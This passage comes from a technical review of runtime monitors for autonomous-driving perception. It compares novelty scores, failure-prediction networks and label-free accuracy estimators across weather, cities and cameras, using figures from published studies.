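Novelty tests can also lead to choosing the wrong monitor. Suppose a second monitor's scores depend only on whether the network fails, with an AUROC of 0.80 for detecting failures both by day and at night. Its scores are somewhat higher at night because there are more failures, but its AUROC for recognising night is only 0.59. It would score far below the first monitor in a test of night detection, although it is better at finding failures. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that their ranking changed with the target. One of them,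 Outside-the-Box, clearly caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. Choosing a perception network by how well its confidence reveals a shift can also mean choosing a less accurate one, because de Jorge and colleagues found that more accurate networks were worse at this.

Guérin and colleagues didn't use driving data. They ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contain small pictures of objects and house numbers, each with a single label. A predicted label is either right or wrong, but a segmentation network gets at least a few pixels wrong in almost every street image, so engineers must decide how many wrong pixels count as a failure. The argument still applies to driving, but the percentages may be quite different.

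*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally did worse at detecting failures. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a large distance in a trained network's feature space doesn't reliably show that an image comes from a different distribution. If they are right, a score based on that distance can be a poor measure of both novelty and error.

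*Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) recommends judging driving monitors by the trade-off between risk and coverage. Coverage is the share of images a monitor accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. In the example, the night detector lowers the risk from 25% to 10% at 50% coverage. With the better network, the risk is 10% with or without the monitor, so rejecting half the images does not reduce it. A safety engineer can set a maximum risk and then see how much of the driving the system could still handle.

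### Warnings where nobody has counted the errors

Engineers can measure how many errors a monitor catches only in conditions for which they have labelled images. No dataset covers everything a car may meet, such as wildfire smoke, a dust storm or a new kind of camera fault. A novelty score needs no examples of these because it is fitted only to the training images. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) takes this approach and aims to let a detector recognise poor imaging conditions without examples of its own failures.

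This doesn't contradict Guérin and colleagues, who also fit their monitors to training images alone. They object to how researchers evaluate monitors. They improved the fit by leaving out the training images that the network gets wrong, which raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with no loss of precision. Engineers can therefore build a monitor without examples of failure and still test it on labelled fog and night images, but they can't be sure that it will do equally well in smoke.

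*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which Guérin also co-wrote, gives some support to the case for novelty scores. It tested monitors for a detector that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. The detector learned from synthetic images in clear daylight. One monitor used only the image and raised an alarm if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges was outside the usual range of the training images. Another used the detector's features and raised an alarm if they were unlike those of correct detections. An image counted as a failure if the detector missed the runway, placed its box inaccurately or drew a false one.

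The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm, calculated separately for failures and for correct images. The fog is artificial.

| Images | Detector failures | Image-only monitor: alarms on failures | Image-only monitor: alarms on correct images | Feature monitor: alarms on failures | Feature monitor: alarms on correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
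| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |

In heavy fog, the image-only monitor caught 96% of the failures and the feature monitor caught 27%. But the image-only monitor rejected nearly every image, including the 71% that the detector handled correctly. At every fog density, it was about as likely to raise an alarm on a correctly handled image as on a failure. The feature monitor missed most of the failures, but it raised alarms about twice as often on failures as on correctly handled images.

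Dario and colleagues consider the false alarms in fog acceptable because fog is rare. Fog is also outside their aircraft's operational design domain, so an alarm is justified whether or not the detector fails.

Alarms also tracked failures poorly under two other alterations. With a medium-strength blur that imitates frosted glass, the detector failed on 39% of the images, almost twice the rate on normal images, but the image-only monitor raised an alarm on 19%, the same as on normal images. With the weakest random noise, the monitor raised an alarm on nearly every image, while the detector failed on 32%. With the strongest noise, the detector failed on 82%, but the alarm rate could hardly rise any further.

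### Between conditions and within one condition

A novelty score can rise with average error from one condition to another without tracking error among images from the same condition. Researchers test the first relationship by averaging the score and the error for each kind of weather and checking whether the averages rise together. They test the second by taking images from one condition, such as night, and checking whether the network makes more errors on those with higher scores. In the runway experiment, alarms and failures both increased with fog density, but within each density the image-only monitor barely distinguished images the network failed on from those it handled correctly.

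In recent driving studies, the evidence linking novelty scores to perception error comes mostly from comparisons between conditions. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, calculated a novelty score from the features of U3HS, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. They compared the score's AUROC for recognising artificial fog with the mIoU of U3HS and of a second network, P2F.

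| Visibility | AUROC for fog | mIoU of P2F (%) | mIoU of U3HS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 metres | 0.68 | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| 300 metres | 0.87 | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| 150 metres | 0.99 | 68.5 | 51.9 |

The correlation between AUROC and mIoU is −0.93 for P2F and −0.96 for U3HS. Schmidt and colleagues infer that fog that is hard to detect also does little harm. This is plausible, and would make missed detections of thin fog less worrying. But each correlation uses three data points, and any two quantities that change steadily with fog density will be strongly correlated. AUROC is also computed over a whole set of images, so it can't show whether the score identifies the foggy streets on which the network does worst.

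Their other results suggest that the score depends strongly on the camera. The AUROC was above 0.99 for ACDC's bad weather and for IDD's Indian streets, but also for A2D2, an Audi dataset the researchers chose as an example of a minor shift. It was lowest, at 0.85, for Foggy Cityscapes, whose images come from the same camera and streets as the training set. They don't report the networks' mIoU on ACDC, IDD or A2D2, so it's unclear whether error followed the same pattern.

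Chen and Wang's master's thesis with Volvo Cars, *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), found a similar link in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained a YOLOv5 detector in one simulated town and measured how far the features of new images lay from the centre of the training features. As they added more noise to images from several towns, this distance grew and the overlap between detected and real objects shrank. Among images with distances close to their proposed threshold, removing those beyond it raised the mean intersection over union from 0.028 to 0.035. They describe this as a 24.6% improvement, but the detector finds almost nothing at either value, so a warning at that distance comes too late to be of much use.

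Driving studies from 2025 and 2026 rarely, if ever, report the correlation between novelty and error for individual images within one kind of weather. Mahin and colleagues give one result per condition because they asked which conditions reduce accuracy. *Semantic Prism* reports how well uncertainty predicts pixel errors, but pools results from fog, night, rain and snow. The closest evidence comes from Keser and colleagues, who found that networks trained on Cityscapes do better on the more familiar images within IDD, though that dataset mixes different roads, light and weather.

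Outside driving, novelty scores have done poorly on this kind of test. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether monitors could flag images in which a YOLOv8 detector had missed a person, using the large COCO collection of everyday photographs. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. The researchers set each monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5% and measured the share of people the detector found in the images the monitor accepted. With three novelty scores based on the detector's features, that share was between 65.1% and 65.5%, hardly better than accepting every image. A network trained to predict missed people raised it to 84.5%, so the images and features contained information about the failures that the novelty scores didn't capture.

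The missing driving test would take little work because ACDC already has the labels. Researchers could calculate the share of wrong pixels in each of its roughly 100 night validation images, rank the images by that share, and compare the ranking with one based on novelty scores. The share of wrong pixels is a better measure here than mIoU, which is unstable for a single image because many classes cover few pixels or none. With 100 images, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from zero. Repeating the test in fog, rain and snow would show whether the link holds in each condition.

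### Two detectors, one score

A score calculated from the image alone gives an image the same value whichever perception network the car uses, and no better feature extractor can remove this limit. Suppose one detector fails on 40 of 100 night images and another fails on the other 60. If a score has an AUROC of 0.8 for the first detector's failures, it must have an AUROC of 0.2 for the second's. Real detectors share many of their failures, because a pedestrian in a dark coat is hard for all of them, so the gap is usually smaller. Engineers can choose a different threshold for each detector, but the score will still rank the images in the same order.

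P2F and U3HS illustrate this. Both learned from Cityscapes, yet P2F's mIoU was about 17 points higher at every fog density. Schmidt and colleagues also added fog to Lost & Found, a dataset of obstacles lying on the road, and measured how well the two networks found the obstacles. As the fog thickened, the AUROC of the novelty score rose from 0.61 to 0.88. From clear air to the thickest fog, U3HS's average precision fell from 55.8% to 50.1%, while P2F's rose slightly, from 66.6% to 69.6%. The same rising score accompanied worse results for one network and no loss at all for the other. (This score uses U3HS's features, so it isn't strictly image-only, but it contains no information about P2F.)

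If two networks have different training images, fitting a separate novelty score for each solves part of the problem. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) compares a detector trained on BDD100K's day images with one trained on day and night images. On the same night images, the first had an mAP of 35.4% and the second 41.1%. A novelty score fitted only to day images would flag every night image as unfamiliar, and one fitted to both would classify most of them as normal. That change is in the right direction because the second detector is better at night, but its mAP there is still more than ten points below its daytime 51.7%, and the refitted score would no longer indicate that difference.

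## What happens in an unfamiliar city?

A network can make errors on images from an unfamiliar city even when they are as sharp and well lit as its training images. Cars may be larger, signs may look different or traffic may keep to the other side of the road, so what the network learned about interpreting images may no longer hold. Fog and darkness are a different problem because they remove information from the image.

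### Appearance, frequency and labels

Compare a street in Hyderabad with one in Karlsruhe, both at midday in clear air. For a patch x of the image, a segmentation network estimates the probability of each label y, which Bayes' rule splits into two factors:

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) · p(y)

p(x|y) describes how objects of a class look, and it changes when cars show more wear or a motorbike carries three people. p(y) is how often the class occurs, and it can change the best label even when the patch looks the same. For example, a distant two-wheeler half hidden behind a van might have an outline that is twice as likely for a motorbike as for a bicycle. If the German training images contain ten bicycles for every motorbike, the probability of a motorbike is 2/(2 + 10), or 17%. If Hyderabad has ten motorbikes for every bicycle, it is 20/(20 + 1), or 95%. A novelty score computed from that patch would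 be the same in both cases.

The meaning of the labels can also change. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) uses a 26-class version of IDD, a dataset of Indian streets. This version adds classes to those in Cityscapes and subdivides some of the existing ones. One added class is drivable ground beside the road, so a network trained on Cityscapes mislabels a muddy verge by IDD's definitions, even in a clear image.

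### Cars of the wrong size

Some errors come purely from geometry. A camera-based detector can estimate how far away a car is from its apparent height:

distance = f · H / h

Here f is the focal length in pixels, H the car's real height and h its height in the image. With f = 1,000, a vehicle that is 50 pixels tall in the image is 30 metres away if it is really 1.5 metres tall, but 38 metres away if it is a 1.9-metre-tall pickup. A detector that has learned to expect 1.5-metre cars would therefore place the pickup eight metres too close, even in a perfect image.

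A different camera causes similar errors. *Towards Model Generalization for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2022) addresses two difficulties, differences between cameras and differences in object size. The camera's mounting height matters too, because a detector can judge distance from how far below the horizon an object touches the ground. In *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), a detector trained on images from a car's camera 1.51 metres above the ground had very low accuracy on images from a robot's camera at 0.75 metres. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object that meets the ground 75 pixels below the horizon is 10 metres from the robot, but a detector that assumes the car's camera height would place it about 20 metres away.

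A laser scanner (lidar) measures distance directly but captures only the near sides of a car, so a detector has to estimate the car's full size from its training data. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) showed how much this matters by training two lidar-only detectors on each of five datasets and testing them on the others. The datasets were KITTI (Karlsruhe), Argoverse (Miami and Pittsburgh), Lyft (Palo Alto), Waymo (Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco) and nuScenes (Boston and Singapore). A detection counted as correct if its three-dimensional box had an intersection over union above 0.7 with the labelled box.

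The table gives average precision in percent for one of the detectors, PointRCNN, on cars up to 70 metres away, including partly hidden ones. Every column except the last starts from the detector trained on KITTI.

| Test data | No change | True sizes substituted | Average difference added to each box | Fine-tuned on resized cars | Fine-tuned on ten local scenes | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
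| Argoverse | 22.2 | 49.3 | 9.3 | 37.1 | 36.5 | 42.8 |
| nuScenes | 8.8 | 17.7 | 7.6 | 15.8 | 12.4 | 20.5 |
| Lyft | 34.2 | 53.0 | 19.1 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 65.5 |
| Waymo | 12.6 | 59.1 | 13.9 | 49.4 | 54.4 | 67.7 |

The German detector lost more than 80% of the achievable precision on Waymo. To find out why, Wang and colleagues tested the American detectors on KITTI with a more lenient overlap threshold. Below about 0.4, these detectors did as well as the one trained on KITTI, which showed that they were finding the cars but drawing boxes that fitted badly. When the researchers replaced the size of each detected box with the true size, leaving its position and rotation unchanged, precision on Waymo rose from 12.6% to 59.1%.

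Under this threshold, a box in exactly the right place still counts as a miss if it is 12% too short, too narrow and too low, because its overlap is 0.88³, or 0.68. Scoring from above ignores height, so the same box has an overlap of 0.88², or 0.77, and counts as correct. That fits the KITTI detector's much higher precision on Waymo, 41.5%, when the researchers scored it from above.

The true sizes of surrounding cars aren't available while driving, so the researchers looked for a correction that needed only the average size of local cars, which vehicle offices or car-sales websites could supply. They calculated how the average length, width and height of local cars differed from those in the German training data. They then resized every labelled car in the training data by that difference, stretched the laser points inside it to match, and fine-tuned the detector on the result. This closed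 between 60% and 72% of the gap on all four datasets. Adding the difference directly to the predicted boxes often made the results worse, because the detector already adjusts its boxes slightly to the larger cars and the full correction overshoots.

Car size is the main problem for only some tasks. *BhopalMLS* (2026) tests networks that assign a class to each laser point in the Indian city of Bhopal. Its controlled retraining experiments trace the loss of accuracy to object subtypes missing from the training data, rather than to size or geometry. This is plausible, because a network that labels points doesn't have to estimate the hidden end of a car, but it does need training examples of hand-carts and auto-rickshaws. A survey, *Urban State Representation for Autonomous Mobility* (2026), still lists object size, along with sensors and layout, among the reasons detectors lose accuracy across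 countries.

### Would a novelty score have noticed?

A novelty score from the car's camera would probably have been high on both Lyft and Waymo, since the camera and the American streets were new. But the German detector kept about half of the achievable precision on Lyft and less than a fifth on Waymo. The size correction almost quadrupled precision on Waymo but would not have changed the score.

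An unfamiliar dataset can even be easier than the one a model was trained on. PointRCNN trained on nuScenes, whose scanner has only 32 beams, reached 20.5% on nuScenes but 29.0% on Waymo, where the laser points are much denser. A monitor that treated Waymo as dangerous because it was unfamiliar would have wrongly predicted a lower score there.

A check on the detector's own outputs could also miss the size problem. When Wang and colleagues ran the Waymo detector in Germany, it kept drawing boxes close to American sizes, so a monitor comparing those boxes with the training data would have detected little difference. Comparing them with the average size of locally registered cars would have revealed the error without a novelty score.

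### Boston and Singapore through the same cameras

These datasets all differ in both their sensors and their cities. NuScenes allows a cleaner test because it uses the same set of cameras in Boston and in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on only the Singapore images and tested them on the Boston images. One network detects objects in three dimensions, and another labels a map of the ground around the car.

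The researchers also tried to make up for the missing city, Boston, with generated images. An image generator kept the road layout and object positions of real Singapore scenes but redrew them in the style of Boston, using descriptions of unlabelled Boston images. The networks trained on these images first and then on the real Singapore ones. As a control, the researchers repeated this with descriptions of Singapore.

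| Training images | Detection, mAP (%) | Map segmentation, mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 10.18 | 43.47 |
| Singapore, plus generated images in Singapore style | 11.24 | 46.12 |
| Singapore, plus generated images in Boston style | 13.06 | 50.84 |
| Both cities | 16.45 | 76.01 |

Leaving out Boston lowered detection by 6.3 points and map segmentation by 32.5. Comparing the two generated styles suggests that Boston's appearance accounts for roughly 1.8 points of the detection drop (29%) and 4.7 points of the segmentation drop (15%). The true shares may be larger, since the generator imitates Boston imperfectly. Even so, much of the segmentation drop probably comes from road layout, which the generated images copied from Singapore.

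The network trained on both cities also had more than twice as many real images, but the amount of data explains little of the difference. With only a fifth of the labelled data, the version with Boston-style images scored 47.88% in segmentation, three points less than with all the labelled data. The test set raises a more serious doubt, because Qian and colleagues describe it as all the Boston scenes and say the reference network was trained on the full dataset. If the training and test data overlap, the reported gap is larger than the true one.

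Comparisons across more countries give similar results. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) trained a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images) on 200,000 samples from China and tested it on data from Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States and other countries. The model's general descriptions of the scene transferred better than its geometric measurements, and its predictions of driving behaviour worsened most.

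Uncertainty scores are also harder to trust if the network adapts to a new city as it drives. A common method adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its outputs, which lowers the uncertainty score whether or not the labels improve. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) warn in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* that this can make a network confidently wrong. Their method therefore also compares the car's actual position with the position predicted a moment earlier.

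### Predicting how other road users will move

The best-known test of uncertainty scores in new cities covers motion prediction, the step after perception. A motion predictor uses a map and the tracked positions of nearby road users to estimate where they will be a few seconds later. It doesn't use camera images, so its results don't directly measure missed pedestrians or wrongly labelled pixels, but they do show how a change of city affects prediction when appearance is not a factor.

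In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) trained predictors on nuScenes data from either Boston or Singapore and tested them in both cities. In Singapore, their best predictor's average error over six seconds was 4.28 metres after local training and 4.48 metres after training in Boston. In Boston, the error was 4.27 metres after local training and 4.97 metres after training in Singapore. This 0.7-metre increase is larger than the 0.45-metre increase when the researchers removed 90% of the same predictor's training data from both cities. So layout and driving habits can cause substantial errors by themselves, and a camera-based score can't reflect driving habits that the camera has not yet recorded.

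In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) made a harder test by changing city and weather together. Their motion data contain 600,000 ten-second scenes from six places, recorded by the test cars of Yandex, a Russian technology company. They trained the predictors on scenes from Moscow without rain or snow. The shifted test scenes came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and included precipitation.

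An ensemble of five predictors had an average error, weighted by the confidence in each predicted path, of 1.03 metres in Moscow and 1.30 metres in the shifted scenes. Its uncertainty score barely distinguished shifted scenes from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.52, and no version the researchers tried exceeded 0.53. They suggest that the future is so uncertain in every city that the effect of a new one is hard to detect.

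The same score was much better at finding errors. Malinin and colleagues replaced the predictions with the true paths, starting with the most uncertain, and plotted the remaining error at each step. The area under this curve is small if the most uncertain predictions are also the worst. Replacing predictions in random order would produce a straight line and an area of 0.54, half the initial error of 1.08 metres. The measured area was 0.26. A score can therefore fail completely at detecting a new city and still rank predictions usefully by error, probably because a car turning at a junction is harder to predict than one waiting at a light in any city. The researchers argue for judging scores by how well they identify errors as well as shift, much as Guérin and colleagues later did.

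### A score from gradients

In April 2026 a different score did much better at recognising the shifted scenes. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, make use of the fact that the car has already observed the last five seconds of each road user's path. They split this path in half and train an additional output stage to predict the second half from the first, without altering the original predictor. In the car, the true second half is already known, so the system can compute the prediction loss L immediately. The score is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to h, the input to the last layer:

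S = ‖∂L/∂h‖

The gradient measures how much the network's internal features would have to change to fit what happened. Its AUROC on Shifts was 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the best earlier method and 0.51 for the loss itself.

A simplified case in one dimension shows how the two can differ. If the network predicts a position μ with standard deviation σ, and the true position is x, the loss is

L = (x − μ)²/(2σ²) + ln σ

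and its gradient with respect to μ has the size |x − μ|/σ². A vague prediction with σ = 2 metres that misses by 2 metres has a loss of 1.2 and a gradient of 0.5. A precise one with σ = 0.25 metres that misses by 0.57 metres has the same loss, but a gradient of 9.1. The gradient thus singles out confident predictions that turn out wrong, which may be more common in an unfamiliar city.

The shifted scenes combine new cities with precipitation, so the result doesn't show which of the two affects the score. On Argoverse, De Vita and colleagues removed certain manoeuvres from the training data and used them as the unfamiliar cases. The gradient was often smaller for these than for familiar manoeuvres, which they attribute to poor training after removing so much data. A monitor has to be set in advance to treat either larger or smaller gradients as a sign of unfamiliarity, and the wrong choice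 turns an AUROC of 0.71 into 0.29.

On Shifts, the researchers measured how well the score recognises the shift, but not whether it is higher where the predictor makes larger errors. They did test failures in a simple traffic simulator, though without a new city or real drivers. One second before a collision at an intersection, the score separated collision runs from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.64 for an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

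### Place, camera or danger

Keser and colleagues found that several novelty scores separate Indian from German images perfectly. One, based on DINOv2, classed more than half of the images in thick artificial fog as normal but none of the Indian ones. By this score, an ordinary sunny street in India is more unusual than a German street in dense fog. Perception error doesn't reliably follow that order. For example, the segmentation networks that de Jorge and colleagues tested were far better calibrated on the Indian dataset IDD than on ACDC's images of bad weather and darkness.

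The camera could explain much of the separation. According to *Solving Scene Understanding for Autonomous Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025), most IDD images are in full HD. Full HD images are 1.78 times as wide as they are high, while the ratio for Cityscapes images is 2. If a feature extractor resizes both to a square, the same car is about 12% wider in the Indian image. The high novelty scores of A2D2 and KITTI also suggest a camera effect, since both datasets show German streets. For fixed traffic cameras, *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (2026) attributes the difference between cities to differences in colour and brightness between cameras.

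Researchers already have the data to test the effects of place and camera separately. *HierDAMap* (2025) uses established divisions of nuScenes into Boston and Singapore, day and night, and dry and rainy scenes, all recorded with the same cameras. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) keeps the scene the same and changes the camera, providing simulated scenes that two different camera set-ups record at the same moment. A novelty score that rose between the two simulated set-ups but hardly changed between Boston and Singapore would be responding to the camera. Running a detector on the same images would show whether its errors changed along with the score.

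Until someone does this, the near-perfect result on IDD shows only that the scores can distinguish one dataset from another. Place and camera probably both contribute, in unknown proportions. The result is poor evidence that the scores detect danger, because they also flag the Indian images that the network labels well.

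## Can perception error be predicted directly, without labels?

Some unfamiliar images are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2025). Engineers can therefore try to predict perception errors directly instead of detecting novelty. They run the perception network on labelled images, record its mistakes, and fit a model that predicts those mistakes from something the car can measure, such as the network's internal features, its outputs or the weather. This method needs labels to fit the model but not to run it in the car. Because the error predictor is also a trained model, it too can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

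An estimate of perception error can apply to one frame, a batch of images or a weather setting. A single-frame estimate is a warning that the detector has probably missed something in the current image. A batch estimate gives the average accuracy over, say, 200 images. An estimate for a weather setting predicts accuracy on certain roads in conditions such as moderate fog after dark, even if nobody has yet driven there in such weather.

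Error is easier to estimate for a batch of frames than for a single frame, because random errors average out. If single-frame estimates are typically off by 20 percentage points and their errors are independent, the average over 100 frames is off by about 20/√100, or 2 points. The gain is smaller for video, because successive frames show nearly the same street. Averaging also can't remove a bias that affects every frame, such as a tendency to overestimate error at night.

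### A second network that predicts the first one's failures

In introspection, a second network learns to predict when the perception network fails. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman list its possible inputs in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* as the raw sensor data, the perception network's intermediate features, its final output, or a combination of these. When the second network predicts a failure, the car can hand control back to a driver or, if it is more automated, carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

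Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained detectors on one part of a driving dataset and ran them on another. They marked every image in which a detector missed at least one vehicle or person, and trained a small network to predict these marks from the detector's features. They tested the small network on the remaining images. The marked images have to be new to the detector, because it makes unusually few mistakes on its own training images.

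Whether a missed object counts as a failure depends on the definition. *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) counts an image as a failure if its mAP is below 0.5. If a detector finds every car but only two of three pedestrians, the mAP is about 0.83, so the image counts as correct despite the missed pedestrian.

The table shows how well three kinds of input predicted a missed object in Keser and Knoll's tests, measured by AUROC.

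| Dataset | Detector | Confidence scores | Last-layer features | Features from several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | DETR | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| BDD100K | DETR | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The detector's features were clearly more informative than its confidence on KITTI's daytime streets, but they added at most 0.02 on BDD100K, which includes night and bad weather.

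With Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, the best monitor overlooked only 3% of the images with a missed object. Its F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, was 0.81:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

These two figures imply that about 31% of the monitor's alarms were false. A monitor that raised an alarm on every image would reach the same F1 if two thirds of the images contained a miss. Keser and Knoll don't report what fraction did, so their monitor may have been much less selective than the 3% suggests.

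*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, October 2026) compares error prediction directly with novelty and confidence, using a lidar detector on nuScenes. A frame counted as a failure if the detector missed a road user within 50 metres in the corridor ahead. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.44, worse than chance, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects and so are more likely to include one with a very high confidence score. A novelty score based on the distance to the nearest failure-free training frames reached 0.62. A network trained to predict failures from the same features reached 0.68, and the best version, which used four successive frames, reached 0.70.

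Even 0.70 is too low for a practical alarm. At the threshold that caught 95% of the failures, the best version also raised an alarm on 76% of the frames without a failure. About 15% of the frames contained a failure, so in 1,000 frames it would catch 145 of 153 failures and raise about 640 false alarms. A similar version predicted failures half a second ahead as accurately as it detected current ones, but Yatbaz and colleagues note that this may be because errors last several frames.

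### When the predictor meets unfamiliar conditions

Keser and Knoll trained and tested each monitor within one dataset, so the test streets and weather were similar to those in training. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, ran a harder test with three driving datasets. They trained the detector on one, trained the monitor on another, and tested both on the third. The monitor had to identify when the detector's mAP over ten successive frames fell below 0.4. They chose ten frames because a tiny change of view can sharply change the mAP of a single frame.

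The table gives AUROCs for Faster R-CNN. Box statistics are values such as the average confidence and size of the boxes.

| Detector trained on | Monitor trained on | Tested on | Box statistics | Last-layer features | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | KITTI | Waymo | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| BDD100K | Waymo | KITTI | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | Waymo | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
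| KITTI | Waymo | BDD100K | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

The two simpler monitors were often close to chance on a new dataset, while the one that used every layer still worked well. Its training may have helped, because it learned from a dataset that was already unfamiliar to the detector, so its examples included the mistakes a detector makes on new streets. Rahman and colleagues also added artificial fog, rain and snow to images during training.

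The exact values are doubtful, however, although the best monitor's large lead is more credible. For the first row, the paper reports that the best monitor caught 95% of the failures with false alarms on 6.4% of the other windows. Any monitor that does this must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.936, or 0.89, but the table gives 0.87. The box-statistics results for a different detector, RetinaNet, are the same four numbers with two swapped, so one of the tables probably contains a copying error.

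### Estimating accuracy from how much the boxes move

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, estimate a detector's mAP on a whole set of unlabelled images. They run the detector twice on each image, the second time with some of its internal features randomly set to zero. They then pair the boxes from the two runs and measure how well each pair overlaps. Boxes that barely move suggest an accurate detector. A straight line converts this stability into an estimate:

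estimated mAP = w₁ · stability + w₀

The researchers fitted w₁ and w₀ to labelled images that they had rotated or altered in colour, sharpness and brightness. They used ten datasets, including BDD100K, Cityscapes and KITTI, fitting on nine and testing on the tenth until each had been the test set. For a RetinaNet detector looking for vehicles, the mAP estimates were off by 2.25 percentage points on average, while the true mAP ranged from 25.2% to 41.2%.

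A constant guess is a useful comparison. Guessing that each dataset's mAP equals the average of the other nine would be off by 5.0 points. Average confidence did worse than this, with an error of 7.6 points. So did the Fréchet distance, a novelty score for whole datasets that compares the mean μ and covariance C of the training and test features:

d = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

For vehicles, estimates based on the Fréchet distance were off by 7.0 points, which was worse than a constant guess that ignored the images. The distance was more useful for pedestrians, where its error was 3.8 points, compared with 3.3 for box stability and 5.8 for a constant guess.

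The test included one set of dark images, ExDark, which contains everyday low-light photographs. On ExDark, box stability was off by 1.5 points, the Fréchet distance by 5.9, and a score based on the entropy of the detector's outputs by only 0.1. Box stability therefore isn't always the best choice in the dark.

Box stability needs a batch of images to predict accuracy well. Yang and colleagues found that it was only weakly linked to accuracy on single images, but predicted accuracy with reasonably low error on sets of more than 50. The link may also fail when mAP is only 1 or 2%, because a detector that misses nearly everything leaves too few boxes to compare.

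The error also depends on the images used to fit the line. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, repeated the vehicle test and found an error of 3.1 points when they fitted the line to images with altered colour and brightness. The error rose to 13.5 points on the same test images when they fitted the line to images with artificial noise, blur, fog, frost and snow. Heavy fog or noise may change the relation between stability and accuracy, because missed vehicles lower the mAP without adding unstable boxes. Their own method compares each final box with the overlapping candidates that the detector discarded, and its error also rose, from 3.0 to 6.6 points.

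### Lane detection in new places, in new weather and at night

In *LanePerf*, Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025) tested methods for estimating a lane detector's accuracy under separate changes of scene, weather and time of day. Using OpenLane, a dataset of labelled road lanes, they trained one version of the detector CLRNet in residential areas, another in clear weather and a third by day. They fitted the estimators for each version only to further images from the same conditions, so the new conditions in the test were unfamiliar to the estimators as well as the detector.

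They compared six ways of estimating F1 for video clips of about 200 frames:

- Average confidence uses the mean confidence of all detected lanes as the estimate.
- Difference of confidence adds a correction, the gap between F1 and average confidence in the familiar conditions.
- Thresholded confidence is the share of lanes whose confidence exceeds a fitted threshold.
- The Fréchet distance and an energy score each use a fitted line to convert their values into F1.
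- LanePerf, the researchers' own method, combines the detector's features for each lane with CLIP's features for the whole image.

The table gives the true F1 in each new condition and the average absolute error of three estimators. F1 in the familiar conditions was 0.60 for residential areas, 0.61 for clear weather and 0.63 for daytime.

| Trained on | Tested on | True F1 | LanePerf error | Average confidence error | Fréchet distance error |
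|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential areas | Highway | 0.60 | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.079 |
| Residential areas | Suburbs | 0.57 | 0.102 | 0.122 | 0.142 |
| Residential areas | Urban streets | 0.41 | 0.119 | 0.135 | 0.206 |
| Residential areas | Parking lots | 0.37 | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.249 |
| Clear weather | Cloudy | 0.55 | 0.119 | 0.145 | 0.155 |
| Clear weather | Overcast | 0.54 | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.155 |
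| Clear weather | Fog | 0.63 | 0.087 | 0.120 | 0.146 |
| Clear weather | Rain | 0.47 | 0.117 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| Day | Dawn or dusk | 0.56 | 0.118 | 0.145 | 0.176 |
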